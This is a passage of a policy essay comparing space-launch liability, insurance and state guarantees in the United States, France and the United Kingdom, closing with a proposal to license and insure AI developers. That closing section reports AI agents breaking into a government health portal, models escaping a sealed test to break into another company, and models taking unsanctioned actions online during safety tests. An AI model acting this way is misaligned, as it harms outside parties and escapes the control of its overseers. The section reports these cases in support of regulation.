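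Ministers acknowledged that they could not say with certainty how much the government might have to pay, but they called the risk of a claim remote and noted that nobody had yet claimed for damage by a British-licensed space object. The Treasury approved the plan in principle. If a member of Parliament objected within the fourteen sitting days, final approval would be delayed while the government examined the objection.

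The government also supports group insurance policies for the whole sector and mutual schemes, in which operators pool their risks. It will explore "Space Re", an arrangement similar to those that support flood and terrorism insurance, but has not committed to creating it.

The lower caps make the conduct rules more important. If regulations 219 to 221 stay as they are, an operator whose cap is £0 and whose licence breach causes £200 million of damage could owe the full amount, quite possibly with no insurance to pay any of it.

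## Who would pay for the same accident under each law?

Suppose a rocket goes off course after lift-off and crashes into a foreign port. The crash destroys warehouses and ships but injures nobody. One of the operator's engineers causes the crash through a careless mistake that does not breach the licence. The operator launched from the country that licensed it, and its insurance is valid.

The calculation uses these figures:

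- The American operator had to carry $150 million of insurance. The French and British operators had to carry €60 million, which is also their operator cap.
- One euro buys $1.25, the rate that GAO used in 2012. The American insurance is then worth €120 million, and the American state guarantee of about $4.18 billion is worth €3,344 million.
- Each operator has €100 million of its own to spend on claims, and no other company is liable.

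The €60 million figure is realistic for France. The legal range is €50 million to €70 million, and an intergovernmental declaration fixes the amount at €60 million for Ariane, Vega and Soyuz rockets (Clerc, 2011, *The French Operations Act. One Year of Implementation*). For the United Kingdom the figure is an assumption, because the regulator calculates the insurance for each launch (CAA, *Insurance and liability*).

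### If the victims sue the operator

Suppose the port's owners sue in the launching state's courts and win. The table shows who bears the loss, in millions of euros.

| Loss | Law | Insurer | Operator's own funds | State | Unpaid to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All three | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | United States, if Congress pays | 120 | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| 500 | United States, if Congress refuses | 120 | 100 | 0 | 280 |
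| 500 | France | 60 | 0 | 440 | 0 |
| 500 | United Kingdom | 60 | 0 | 440 | 0 |
| 5,000 | United States, if Congress pays | 120 | 100 | 3,344 | 1,436 |
| 5,000 | United States, if Congress refuses | 120 | 100 | 0 | 4,780 |
| 5,000 | France | 60 | 0 | 4,940 | 0 |
| 5,000 | United Kingdom | 60 | 0 | 4,940 | 0 |

If the damage is €50 million, the three laws give the same result because insurance covers all of it. At €500 million, victims of the French and British launches still receive full compensation, but victims of the American launch depend on Congress for it. If Congress refuses to pay, the operator owes €380 million, spends its €100 million and goes bankrupt.

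A €5 billion loss exceeds the American guarantee, so victims would not be fully compensated even if Congress paid the maximum. The shortfall would be much larger if Congress followed the clause that limits a compensation plan to $1.5 billion without mentioning inflation. The government would then pay €1.2 billion, leaving €3.58 billion unpaid.

Winning the lawsuit would be harder in some countries than in others. A French operator is liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, wherever the rocket lands. British law spares victims from proving fault only for damage in the United Kingdom, so the port's owners would probably have to prove negligence. The American insurance and guarantee provisions do not specify whether victims must prove fault, but they reserve third-party claims for the federal courts (govinfo's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*).

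The owners might prefer to sue in their own country. This wouldn't affect a French operator, because its state guarantee also covers foreign judgments. A British operator is less protected, because a foreign court might ignore the limit in its licence and order it to pay the whole €500 million. Section 35 of the 2018 Act lets the government help an operator with the difference between its liability, as limited by its licence, and its insurance, but in this example both are €60 million, so the difference is zero. The government could still compensate the victims directly, but if the operator had assets in their country, those might be seized.

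### If their government claims instead

The port's owners could instead ask their own government to claim the €500 million under the Liability Convention. The launching state then pays and seeks reimbursement afterwards. If it pays in full, the result is as follows, in millions of euros.

| Launching state | Pays | Recovers | How it recovers the money | Bears itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500 | 120 | As an insured party under the operator's policy | 380 |
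| France | 500 | 60 | As an insured party, or by recourse against the operator | 440 |
| United Kingdom | 500 | 60 | Through the operator indemnity, which the insurance normally covers | 440 |

In France and the United Kingdom, each party pays the same amount after a treaty claim as after a lawsuit. In the United States, that is true only if Congress would have funded the compensation plan. If Congress would have refused, the treaty claim shifts €380 million of the cost from the operator and the victims to the government.

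Congress therefore has less to gain from refusing to pay than it seems, at least when the victims are foreign. If they could not collect in full from the operator, their government could claim the rest from the United States under the treaty, provided the deadline had not passed. American victims of the same accident would not have this option.

The limit on the American guarantee has the same weakness. After a €5 billion accident, a full treaty claim would leave the United States owing €4.88 billion after the insurer's contribution, €1.536 billion more than the guarantee's limit. The United States could try to negotiate a smaller settlement, but so could France or the United Kingdom.

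Who pays also depends on whether a state can claim from the operator or only from the insurer. If the insurer collapsed before paying anything, France and the United Kingdom could each recover €60 million from the operator. The United States would bear the whole €500 million, because its rights under the policy would be worthless and the launch law gives it no claim against the operator.

### If the operator knew the launch was unsafe

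Suppose the facts are the same, except that the operator's managers learn before lift-off that the system for destroying the rocket if it goes off course does not work, and order the launch anyway. If the courts treat this as wilful misconduct, or in France as *faute intentionnelle* (intentional fault), and the insurer still pays, the €500 million loss would be divided as follows, in millions of euros.

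| Law | Route | Insurer | Operator's own funds | State | Unpaid to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Lawsuit | 120 | 100 | 0 | 280 |
| United States | Treaty claim | 120 | 0 | 380 | 0 |
| France or United Kingdom | Lawsuit | 60 | 100 | 0 | 340 |
| France or United Kingdom | Treaty claim | 60 | 100 | 340 | 0 |

In a lawsuit, the operator loses the state guarantee under all three laws. This is meant to punish the operator, but most of the cost falls on the victims, because a company with €100 million cannot pay damages several times that amount. The victims would do much better to ask their government to bring a treaty claim, which does not depend on how the operator behaved.

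In a treaty claim, misconduct removes the operator's liability cap in France and the United Kingdom. Either state can then pursue the operator for the full €440 million that insurance does not cover, but it will collect only the operator's €100 million. In the United States, misconduct does not affect the treaty claim, because the launch law gives the government no recourse against the operator, careful or not. The operator therefore keeps its €100 million unless the government has a separate claim, for example under a contract for the use of a federal launch site.

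The FAA could fine the company, but fines are small by comparison. The maximum is $100,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly breaking its licence requirements during two launches.

Articles 19 and 20 of France's Space Operations Act normally stop companies involved in a launch from suing one another over an accident, unless the fault was intentional (Légifrance). In that case, the owner of the satellite on board could also sue the launch company for the loss of the satellite.

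The insurer might refuse to pay, since a policy may exclude deliberate misconduct. If it did, the insurance money would not be available to victims who sued or to a launching state facing a treaty claim.

The three laws also differ on how bad an operator's conduct must be before it loses its protection. The British operator would lose it most easily, because gross negligence is enough, and so is any breach of the licence or the rules that causes the damage. The French outcome is the least certain. Clerc and Mariez (2008), two CNES lawyers who translated the Act into English, render *faute intentionnelle* as "wilful misconduct", which can cover knowingly taking a serious risk. But a French court might require proof that the managers intended to cause damage. In that case, the company would keep both its cap and the guarantee, because its managers had no such intent.

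Carrez opposed a French exception for serious breaches partly because he thought the term too imprecise. The British rule avoids that problem by covering minor breaches too.

### Which differences in design matter most?

| | United States | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch insurance | Calculated for each launch, up to $500 million | Normally €60 million | Calculated for each launch |
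| State guarantee | About $4.2 billion above the insurance | No limit | No limit |
| Recovery of a treaty payment | Only as an insured party | Recourse up to the cap | Operator indemnity up to the cap |
| Public money | Congress decides, normally after the accident | Parliament authorised the guarantee in advance | Ministers have a legal duty to pay |

A calculated insurance requirement can leave the state paying more or less than a fixed one. In the example, the American government pays €60 million less than the French state after a €500 million accident, but only because the example assumes $150 million of insurance. The requirements that GAO found in 2012 ranged from about $23 million to $267 million. With $23 million of insurance, the American government would pay about €482 million after the €500 million accident, and would also pay nearly €32 million after the €50 million one. With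 $267 million, it would pay about €286 million after the larger accident. In France, the state's share of the €500 million would vary only from €430 million to €450 million across the whole legal range of caps.

The method therefore matters most for losses of tens or hundreds of millions of euros. After a €5 billion accident, the difference between €60 million and €120 million of insurance is only 1.2% of the loss.

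For very large losses, the limit on the government's guarantee matters far more than the insurance. Of the four main launching countries that GAO compared, the United States was the only one that capped its guarantee. China promised to cover claims above $100 million without limit. Russia did the same above $80 million for its small Start rockets and above $300 million for Soyuz and Proton. These figures come from studies published in 2002 and 2006, so the thresholds may have changed.

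An unlimited guarantee helps foreign victims less than it helps the state's own nationals or the operator. The launching state already owes foreign victims' governments unlimited compensation under the Convention, but its own nationals cannot use the Convention, and the operator could go bankrupt without the guarantee. A government that wanted to limit its spending could therefore save more reliably on domestic victims than on foreign ones, but this would be hard to defend politically.

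A state's right of recourse and its status as an insured party produce similar results after an ordinary accident, when the insurer pays. Recourse is useful in unusual cases, such as when the insurer is insolvent or the operator was reckless, but its value depends on the operator's assets. In the misconduct example, France has a legal claim to €440 million but collects €100 million.

A government could combine insured status with recourse, as France does. Insured status lets it claim quickly on the operator's policy, and recourse lets it claim against the operator if the policy doesn't pay. Adding recourse up to the insured amount would cost a careful operator little, since it already has to insure that sum.

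A government's standing promise to pay matters most to victims who sue and to companies that need investors. Under American law, a company that causes a €500 million accident cannot be sure of surviving it until Congress votes. A French or British company knows in advance that its government has agreed to pay the excess, as long as the company meets the conditions. American law gives Congress more control over public spending, but the earlier treaty example suggests that this control is weaker when the victims are foreign.

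The laws also differ on whether the operator can recover the compensation from a supplier. Suppose the rocket crashed because of a defective engine, not the operator's own mistake. Under Article 19 of the French Act, once the insurance or the guarantee has compensated the victims, the operator cannot claim from the engine maker unless the fault was intentional. Clerc defends such protection partly because a small manufacturer's potential liability is out of proportion to the price of its parts. For accidents in the United Kingdom, the *Space Industry Act 2018* lets the operator claim from whoever was responsible if the operator is liable only because victims need not prove fault. The British rule gives suppliers more reason to be careful, but they may each need insurance for the same accident.

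A liability cap alone may not attract many operators to a country. Satellite Today's *Competing for Space Business* reported that satellite operators in Belgium and the Netherlands had capped liability or a state guarantee for damage in orbit, while most of their European competitors faced unlimited liability. Yet the two countries together had granted only two licences in five years, against about 50 in the United Kingdom, where liability had been unlimited until the 2015 reform. The comparison does not account for the size of each country's space industry, so it cannot show that caps have no effect.

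## Has the state guarantee been used, and does it make operators less careful?

No government appears to have ever paid under a state guarantee for a commercial launch. In 2012, GAO reported that no third-party claim anywhere in the world had exceeded a launch company's insurance. According to the FAA, insurers had paid nothing for American commercial launches, though they had paid some fairly small claims after military and NASA failures. A broker told GAO that a 2006 Air Force launch failure caused about $30 million of property damage. NASA put the property damage from the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* at about $1.2 million.

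GAO's 2012 finding almost certainly still holds, although neither GAO nor the FAA seems to have updated it. A payment since then would be hard to miss. Congress would have had to vote the money for an American payment, and a French one would have needed a court judgment above about €60 million, which the press would surely have reported. In Britain, the ministers who proposed lower caps for satellite operators noted that nobody had yet claimed for damage by a British-licensed space object.

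Rockets may have killed bystanders despite the lack of claims. *More Than a Wing and a Prayer* (Brennan, Kousky and Macauley, 2009) mentions news reports that rockets veering off course in China killed large numbers of people in the 1990s, although the Chinese government disputes the figures. Chinese victims of a Chinese rocket cannot use the Liability Convention, so such a disaster might never produce a claim that outsiders could count.

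### Claims over Starship

The best-known recent damage has come from SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship. *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft, reports broken windows and damaged cars in Port Isabel, Texas, after the first Starship exploded in April 2023. In January 2025, another Starship broke up and dropped debris on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The FAA had no reports of injuries and was checking claims of property damage, according to Fortune (2025). The islands' government described the damage as minor, according to Space Explored.

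The United Kingdom could have claimed compensation for this damage from the United States without proving fault, but it does not seem to have done so. By Perry's count, Canada's claim over Cosmos 954 was still the only formal one at the end of 2025. The Convention normally gives a state one year to claim.

SpaceX or its insurer may have paid some islanders privately. In California, Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Launch Related Damage Claims* tells residents to email SpaceX's insurance department with photographs and the date of the damage. Such settlements need not become public, so nobody outside the companies knows how many small claims there have been.

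About 80 Texas homeowners sued SpaceX in federal court on 30 April 2026. They say noise, vibration and sonic booms from 11 Starship test flights cracked their walls and shifted their foundations. Broadband Breakfast's *South Texas Residents Sue SpaceX Over Alleged Damage Caused by Starship* (2026) puts the claim at $10 million, while IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Faces Major Lawsuit as Starship Tests Destroy Homes in Port Isabel* reports that the homeowners did not specify a sum. One homeowner had a repair estimate of $100,000, and if all the homes needed that much work, the total would be about $8 million.

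The smallest insurance requirement that GAO found in 2012 was about $23 million for a single launch, and the Texas claims are spread over 11 flights. Unless a jury awarded many times the cost of repairs, the case would not come close to triggering the state guarantee. The case is also far from over. Law360's *Texas Homeowners Say SpaceX Stalling In Rocket Noise Suit* reports that the homeowners have asked the judge to refuse SpaceX's request to pause discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence.

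### How little a clean record proves

The clean record of about 1,000 American launches is weak evidence about the risk of injury to bystanders, and even weaker evidence about the risk of accidents large enough to exceed the insurance.

If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 10,000 per launch, a thousand times the FAA's threshold, there would still be about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 launches without one. At the threshold of 1 in 10 million, that chance would be 99.99%. A clean record is likely in both cases, but if every such accident used up the whole American guarantee of about $4.18 billion, the expected cost to taxpayers would be about $418,000 per launch at the higher probability and $418 at the lower one.

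Brennan and colleagues made a similar calculation using the original $1.5 billion and the FAA's probability, and found that the guarantee was worth only $150 per launch. They were puzzled that companies would lobby for it. Companies may do so because they are extremely averse to catastrophic losses, or because they believe the risk is orders of magnitude larger than the government's estimates. The paper suggests that they may have good reason to believe this, since there have been too few launches to estimate such small probabilities.

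If the FAA's probabilities are right, the guarantee costs the public almost nothing, and losing it should hardly matter to a company that can tolerate some risk. If they are much too low, the guarantee is a substantial subsidy. Its supporters could fairly reply that private cover might be expensive even for a tiny risk, because insurers charge more when they cannot estimate the odds. But the guarantee would then still be a subsidy, because the government would be giving companies free cover that is expensive to buy.

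### The case for public cover

Congress created the American guarantee when liability insurance was scarce. According to Brennan and colleagues, insurers had paid for several satellites lost in launch failures between 1983 and 1985, and for another lost on the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some then left the satellite market. Launch companies wanted help competing with European, Chinese and Soviet rivals. The executive branch and some members of Congress opposed direct subsidies, and the guarantee seems to have been a compromise. Congress approved it for five years, after which it would review whether the guarantee was still needed.

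Insurance has become easier to buy since then, but insurers still limit how much they will cover. In 2012 they told GAO that they could generally provide about $500 million of liability cover per launch, though one thought $1 billion might be possible. Worldwide premiums for space liability insurance came to about $25 million a year, so a single $500 million claim would have equalled 20 years of premiums. Insurers doubted that launch companies could afford the premiums for much more than $500 million of cover.

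The industry's most common argument for the guarantee is foreign competition. China, France and Russia promised unlimited cover, and the FAA's 2002 study found that Australia, Brazil, India and Japan did too. At a public meeting in 2001, industry representatives complained to the FAA that foreign rivals used the American guarantee's expiry date to win customers.

There is little evidence that a guarantee wins much business. The FAA study concluded that it was impossible to quantify how much the American scheme was needed to keep launch companies competitive. Launch customers told GAO that they chose mainly on price and reliability. Launch companies expected to pass on any extra insurance costs to customers if the guarantee ended, but GAO could not tell whether the higher prices alone would drive customers abroad.

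The history of the launch market also suggests that other things matter more than the guarantee. *Commercial Space Launch Act* (Cackley and Dillingham, 2012), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that American companies carried out only about 17% of the world's commercial launches from 2002 to 2011, and none in 2011, even though they had the guarantee throughout. In 2025, SpaceX alone launched 165 times, and 157 of those launches used boosters that had flown before, according to the Miami Herald. Many carried SpaceX's own satellites, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Even so, reusable rockets explain the recovery much better than the guarantee, which was there all along. American companies might have done even worse in the 2000s without it, but nobody can check that.

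Treaty liability gives a government a different reason to offer a guarantee, since it may have to compensate foreign victims anyway. This reason does not apply to Americans, who cannot claim under the Convention and who live closest to the launch sites in Florida, California and Texas. It also does not justify sparing the operator the cost, because a government worried about treaty claims has at least as much reason to demand more insurance or a right of recourse against the operator.

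### What private insurers could take on

GAO's figures from 2012 weaken the argument that the guarantee is needed because private insurance is scarce. The average operator had to insure about $99 million, and the federal guarantee covered roughly the next $2.7 billion. If insurers could provide $500 million, they could have taken over about the first $400 million of the federal coverage, or 15% of it.

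Insurance cost about 1% of the sum insured or less, so another $400 million of cover would have cost up to $4 million per launch at the same rate. The premium might have been lower, because losses are less likely to be large enough to reach the extra cover. Brennan and colleagues give launch prices of about $10 million for a very small satellite and $140 million or more for a large one. Operators could have afforded the extra premium on a large launch, but it would have been a serious burden on a small one unless insurers charged less for small rockets.

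Limited insurance capacity is therefore a good argument for public cover above about $500 million, but not for starting it at $99 million. Public cover starts that low because Congress tied the insurance requirement to the maximum probable loss, even where more private cover is available.

The industry committee that reported in 2024 thought it would probably be impossible to require $300 million to $400 million of insurance across the industry, so insurers in 2012 may have been describing what they could cover for an occasional launch. Some insurers and brokers also told GAO that a large loss might reduce the available cover below what the FAA required, although one risk expert expected higher prices to attract new insurers.

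### The options in the FAA's 2002 study

The FAA study assessed ten options against five objectives. Its results were as follows.

| Objective | Options that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Enough insurance capacity, including for catastrophes | Current scheme; tax subsidies |
| International competitiveness | Current scheme; trust funds; self-insurance; captive insurance; catastrophe bonds |
| A framework familiar to customers and contractors | Current scheme; higher compulsory insurance; a $1 billion guarantee with no expiry date |
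| A viable and robust launch industry | Current scheme; tax subsidies |
| Launch participants bear the full cost | Compulsory insurance without a guarantee; neither insurance nor a guarantee |

In captive insurance, a company or the industry owns its insurer. Catastrophe bonds pay investors interest for the risk of losing their money if a disaster happens. The study considered most of these alternatives with and without the guarantee.

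The current scheme met four of the five objectives, more than any alternative the FAA studied in detail. The agency expected an unlimited guarantee, or one with fewer conditions, to meet four as well, but set both aside because it thought they would increase the government's potential bill too much.

The choice of objectives favoured the current scheme. One objective is to provide a familiar framework, which the current scheme was almost certain to meet, and three others concern the health of the industry or its insurance. Full compensation for victims and greater care by companies are covered only indirectly, through the objective that launch participants bear the full cost. A study that gave more weight to either could have reached a different conclusion.

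The last row of the table also contains a mistake. Abolishing both the guarantee and the compulsory insurance would make companies liable for the full cost of an accident, but a company with few assets would go bankrupt and leave the victims to bear most of the loss.

### Moral hazard and companies that cannot pay

Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. A state guarantee creates this risk, since the operator saves nothing by preventing damage that the government would have paid for.

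Bankruptcy has a similar effect. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident just large enough to bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court awards against it.

An invented example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a better safety system would halve that chance for $20,000 per launch. The system would reduce the expected damage from $100,000 to $50,000, a net gain to society of $30,000 per launch. Leaving insurance aside, an operator that considered only its own liability would reason as follows.

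| Operator's assets | Operator cap | Most it can lose | Expected saving per launch | Buys the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | None | $300 million | $15,000 | No |
| $300 million | $500 million | $300 million | $15,000 | No |
| $300 million | $60 million | $60 million | $3,000 | No |
| $5 billion | None | $1 billion | $50,000 | Yes |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $25,000 | Yes |
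| $5 billion | $60 million | $60 million | $3,000 | No |

A $500 million cap makes no difference to the smaller operator, because the cap is higher than its assets. The operator would not buy the system even with unlimited liability. A $60 million cap weakens its incentive. If the system cost $10,000, the operator would buy it with no cap or a $500 million cap, but not with a $60 million cap.

The cap matters more for the richer operator. Without it, that operator would be liable for the whole $1 billion and choose the safety system that society would want. With a $60 million cap, it has no more reason to be careful than a company whose total assets are $60 million.

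SpaceX, the largest American operator, is in the second group. It had revenue of $18.67 billion and lost $4.9 billion in 2025, and it sought a valuation of $1.75 trillion when it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The whole American guarantee is less than a quarter of that revenue. SpaceX could probably raise the money to pay such a claim itself, so it needs the guarantee less than a small company does. The guarantee also weakens SpaceX's incentive to be careful, which it would not do for a small company.

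Unlimited liability is therefore a poor way to make small operators careful, and compulsory insurance works better. It ensures that victims receive at least the insured sum, and gives the insurer a reason to check the operator's safety. It improves safety more when the insurer can observe how careful the operator is and adjust the premium accordingly. If every operator pays the same premium, insurance removes their financial reason to prevent the damage it covers.

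### When the government also affects the risk

Brennan and colleagues, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, examine an unusual form of this problem. In 2009, most American commercial launches took place at Air Force sites, where Air Force officers decided whether to destroy a rocket that went off course. The risk to the public therefore depended on how careful both the company and the government were.

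The paper models how much care each would take. Let *x* be the damage to third parties, *M* the MPL, and *c*ₗ and *c*ᵍ what the company and the government spend on care. *E* stands for the average over all possible outcomes, including launches with no accident. If the company or its insurer pays for damage up to *M* and the government pays the rest, the costs are:

- for society: *E*[*x*] + *c*ₗ + *c*ᵍ
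- for the company: *E*[the smaller of *x* and *M*] + *c*ₗ
- for the government: *E*[the part of *x* above *M*] + *c*ᵍ.

The best outcome minimises the first sum, but the company considers only the second and the government only the third. Suppose a $1,000 inspection would reduce expected damage by $1,500, with $600 of the reduction below *M* and $900 above it. Society would gain $500, but the company would not pay for the inspection because it would save only $600. The government can also reject worthwhile precautions, because it gains nothing from preventing damage that the company pays for.

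The paper concludes that, under some reasonable assumptions, total care will be too low. The company and the government may both take too little care, or one may partly make up for the other. For instance, if the company's care affects only smaller accidents, the company may take more care because the government is taking less.

Unlike the formula above, the paper's formula for the company leaves out the amount *M* that the company or its insurer would still owe after a larger accident. It therefore exaggerates how much the guarantee weakens the company's incentive to take care. Correcting this does not reverse the result, as long as the company's care reduces the expected damage above *M*.

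In theory, Brennan and colleagues would prefer a simple negligence rule. A company would pay for all the damage if it failed to take due care, and otherwise would pay nothing, even for damage below the MPL. Companies would then have a strong reason to take due care. The government would pay for any remaining accidents, so it would have a reason to run its launch sites carefully.

None of the three national laws works this way. The British conduct rules come closest, but a careful British operator still owes money up to the cap.

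A negligence rule would require the government to judge accurately, usually after an accident, whether the company had been careful enough. The authors acknowledge that this may not be possible, and that sharing the loss may then be the best available choice. The rule would also deter a small company less than it does in the model, since the company could go bankrupt before paying for a large accident.

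The argument for public cover is weaker when a company runs the launch itself. Brennan and colleagues opposed extending the guarantee to commercial spaceports for this reason. SpaceX now launches Starship from its own site in Texas, where the government regulates the flight but is much less involved in running it.

### Do other pressures keep operators careful?

Supporters of a guarantee can reply that liability is only one of several reasons for an operator to be careful. An operator also has to satisfy its regulator and pay insurance premiums, it wants to avoid losing its rocket, and it would lose the guarantee for serious misconduct.

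Regulation is probably the most effective of these, because it applies no matter who pays for an accident. Before the Starship flight of January 2025, the FAA required SpaceX to map the hazard areas and keep each person's risk of becoming a casualty to one in a million for members of the public on land or on ships, according to Jalopnik's *Latest Starship Explosion Trashes Poor Caribbean Island*. The FAA said that the risk did not exceed this limit on any Caribbean island. After the accident, it told SpaceX to investigate and barred it from flying again until the FAA had reviewed its corrective measures or accepted that the failure had not endangered the public. A company that loses months of launches after an accident has a strong reason to prevent one. Brennan and colleagues also accept that regulations may leave companies little choice about how careful to be.

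But regulators can be pressured too. In 2025 the FAA let SpaceX increase its Starship launches from five a year to 25, although two of the rockets had recently exploded. According to ProPublica, the British government wrote to a senior American diplomat the following week about the danger to people in the British Virgin Islands, Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands. The FAA may have had good technical reasons, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was then one of President Trump's closest advisers. Brennan and colleagues point out that a government balances the interests of the launch industry, taxpayers and people at risk according to their political influence. People on those islands had very little influence, because they have no vote in American elections.

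Premiums are a weaker safeguard. The premium for an average launch was around $1 million in 2012, so doubling it for a careless operator would have added little to the price of a large launch. Premiums also reflect only the damage that the policy covers. An operator that takes steps to prevent a $2 billion accident may save nothing on a $99 million policy unless those steps also make accidents in general less likely.

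The loss of the rocket is more expensive. According to Moneywise, SpaceX does not usually insure its rockets, satellites or payloads, so it bears these losses itself. In its *S-1/A*, a document for its share sale, SpaceX also warns investors that an accident could seriously harm its reputation and business. This risk is clearly real, although companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents. Brennan and colleagues think a company protecting its own property might take enough care to protect the public as well, in which case the liability rules would not affect its behaviour.

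However, a company's interest in protecting its rocket does not always protect the public. The company loses the same rocket whether it crashes into the sea or into a town, so this interest gives it a reason to prevent crashes, but not to choose a longer route around a populated area. The choice of route will become more important because SpaceX expects its reusable vehicles to fly over populated land for extended periods when they return.

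Protecting the public can even conflict with protecting the rocket. Safety officers draw lines around a rocket's planned route and may destroy the rocket if it crosses them. Narrower lines reduce the danger to the public but increase the chance of destroying a rocket that would have recovered. A company that cares mainly about its rocket would want wider lines.

Test flights weaken the incentive further, because the company already expects it may lose the rocket. According to Space Explored, SpaceX regarded the January 2025 flight as a success because its aim was to collect data. That is a sensible way to develop a rocket, but it means the fear of losing one protects the public less during tests, when failures are more likely.

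Misconduct exclusions do little to encourage ordinary care in the United States or France. The Texas homeowners accuse SpaceX of "conscious indifference", which they say amounts to gross negligence under state law. Even if a court agreed, SpaceX would lose the guarantee only if its behaviour also counted as wilful misconduct. The British exclusion is much wider and gives operators a stronger reason to follow the rules, but less reason to do more than they require.

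These arguments, including my own, rest on reasoning about incentives. Brennan and colleagues offer a theoretical model but do not test it against data on how companies behave. Accident records cannot settle the question either, because no country has had enough large accidents to compare the years before and after it introduced a cap.

Regulators could look for indirect evidence of whether the guarantee makes operators less careful. The United Kingdom capped most operators' liability to the government at €60 million in 2015, so they could compare what the same companies spent on safety before and after. In the United States, the guarantee briefly lapsed for new applications at the start of 2013 and 2014. Those gaps were probably too short to change how companies built rockets, but FAA records might show whether companies proposed different routes or hurried to apply before the guarantee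 lapsed.

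## Could a state make AI developers insure against harm abroad and repay what it pays?

A government could pass such a law now, but it would not have the main reason governments had for passing their space laws. Under the Liability Convention, the United States, France and the United Kingdom can owe another state compensation for a private rocket accident even if nobody was careless. No treaty appears to put a *host state* (the state where a frontier AI developer is based) in that position for AI harm abroad. The nearest candidate, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, requires its parties to provide remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but does not make one state pay another for damage. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the debate over AI liability still deals mainly with national law, even though companies train, adapt and sell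 the same model across many countries.

General international law is less demanding of a host state than the space treaties are, because it makes a state responsible for a private company's acts only if the state itself failed to take due care. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. A government seeking compensation for AI harm would therefore have to show what the host government knew, or should have known, and which reasonable precaution it neglected. Governments have hardly begun to agree on what those precautions are, so the claim would be hard to win.

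Australia would have faced this difficulty in 2026. On 19 June, an *agent* (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Under a treaty like the Liability Convention, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving fault. As the law stands, Australia would have to prove that the American government was careless about a test inside a private company.

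A host state can still adopt the domestic parts of the space model without a treaty. It can license developers, require them to carry insurance, and let foreign victims sue them on the same terms as its own citizens. It could also write a right of recourse into its law now and accept liability to other states later. But a state that acted alone would impose a cost on its developers that their foreign rivals did not bear.

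The countries at risk could also refuse to let a developer sell there without proof of liability insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that nearly all major oil terminals similarly turn away tankers without such insurance. The threat of refusal would only put pressure on developers that wanted customers in the country.

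### Lessons from nuclear power

Tran looks for models in the arrangements for nuclear power, vaccine injuries and financial crises. Tran proposes no particular institution, but expects an effective system to combine liability without proof of fault, a single company for victims to claim against, shared compensation funds, and risk-sharing between states.

The nuclear treaties come closest to this. Under the Paris Convention, which covers mainly western European countries, at least €700 million comes from the reactor operator's insurance, another €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. These layers resemble those in space law, but the treaty itself sets their minimum size, and victims claim from the operator instead of relying on their government to claim from another government.

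Tran doubts that legislators could identify the AI equivalent of a reactor operator, calling the choice "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". One large company runs a reactor at a single site, whereas an AI model may pass from its developer to a cloud provider, then to a firm that adapts it, and then to that firm's customers. The firm that adapts it may be too small to pay for a serious accident, and the developer may not know what that firm is doing.

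That seems too pessimistic for the largest models, which come from only a handful of companies. French space law makes the launch company liable for a subcontractor's defective bolt, even when the launch company is not at fault, because victims need one insured defendant. A host state could make the developer liable for the same reason. This would sometimes be unfair, which is why Germany and Austria objected to the equivalent rule when the Paris Convention was being drafted. A careful exception for deliberate wrongdoing by others would remove some of the unfairness.

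### Which act should need a licence?

A launch is easy to license because it happens on a known date at a known place. An AI developer trains a model, may release it, and then runs it for months or years. A law could require a licence for any of these steps.

Training is the easiest to detect, because it takes a lot of computing power. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) both use the amount of computation in training to decide which developers have extra duties. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary inquiry recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). But a company can avoid such a condition by training elsewhere, and the amount of computation is a poor guide to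 what people will later do with the model.

A licence that started at release, which looks more like a launch, would not have covered the Medicare agent. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the agent as an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Nor would the licence have covered the OpenAI models that escaped from a sealed test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing is risky because developers may switch safeguards off to see what a model can do. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer, had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

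Operating a model is therefore the best trigger for requiring a licence, as long as the law defines operation broadly. A developer should need a licence before it runs, whether for training, testing or customers, any model that could act on other people's computers if its safeguards failed. A rule that applied only when the developer intended to connect a model to the internet would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. One licence could cover all of a developer's models for a year, much as one FAA licence can cover many launches.

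A developer would need separate permission to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model and run it without the developer, so the developer's operating licence would not cover those copies.

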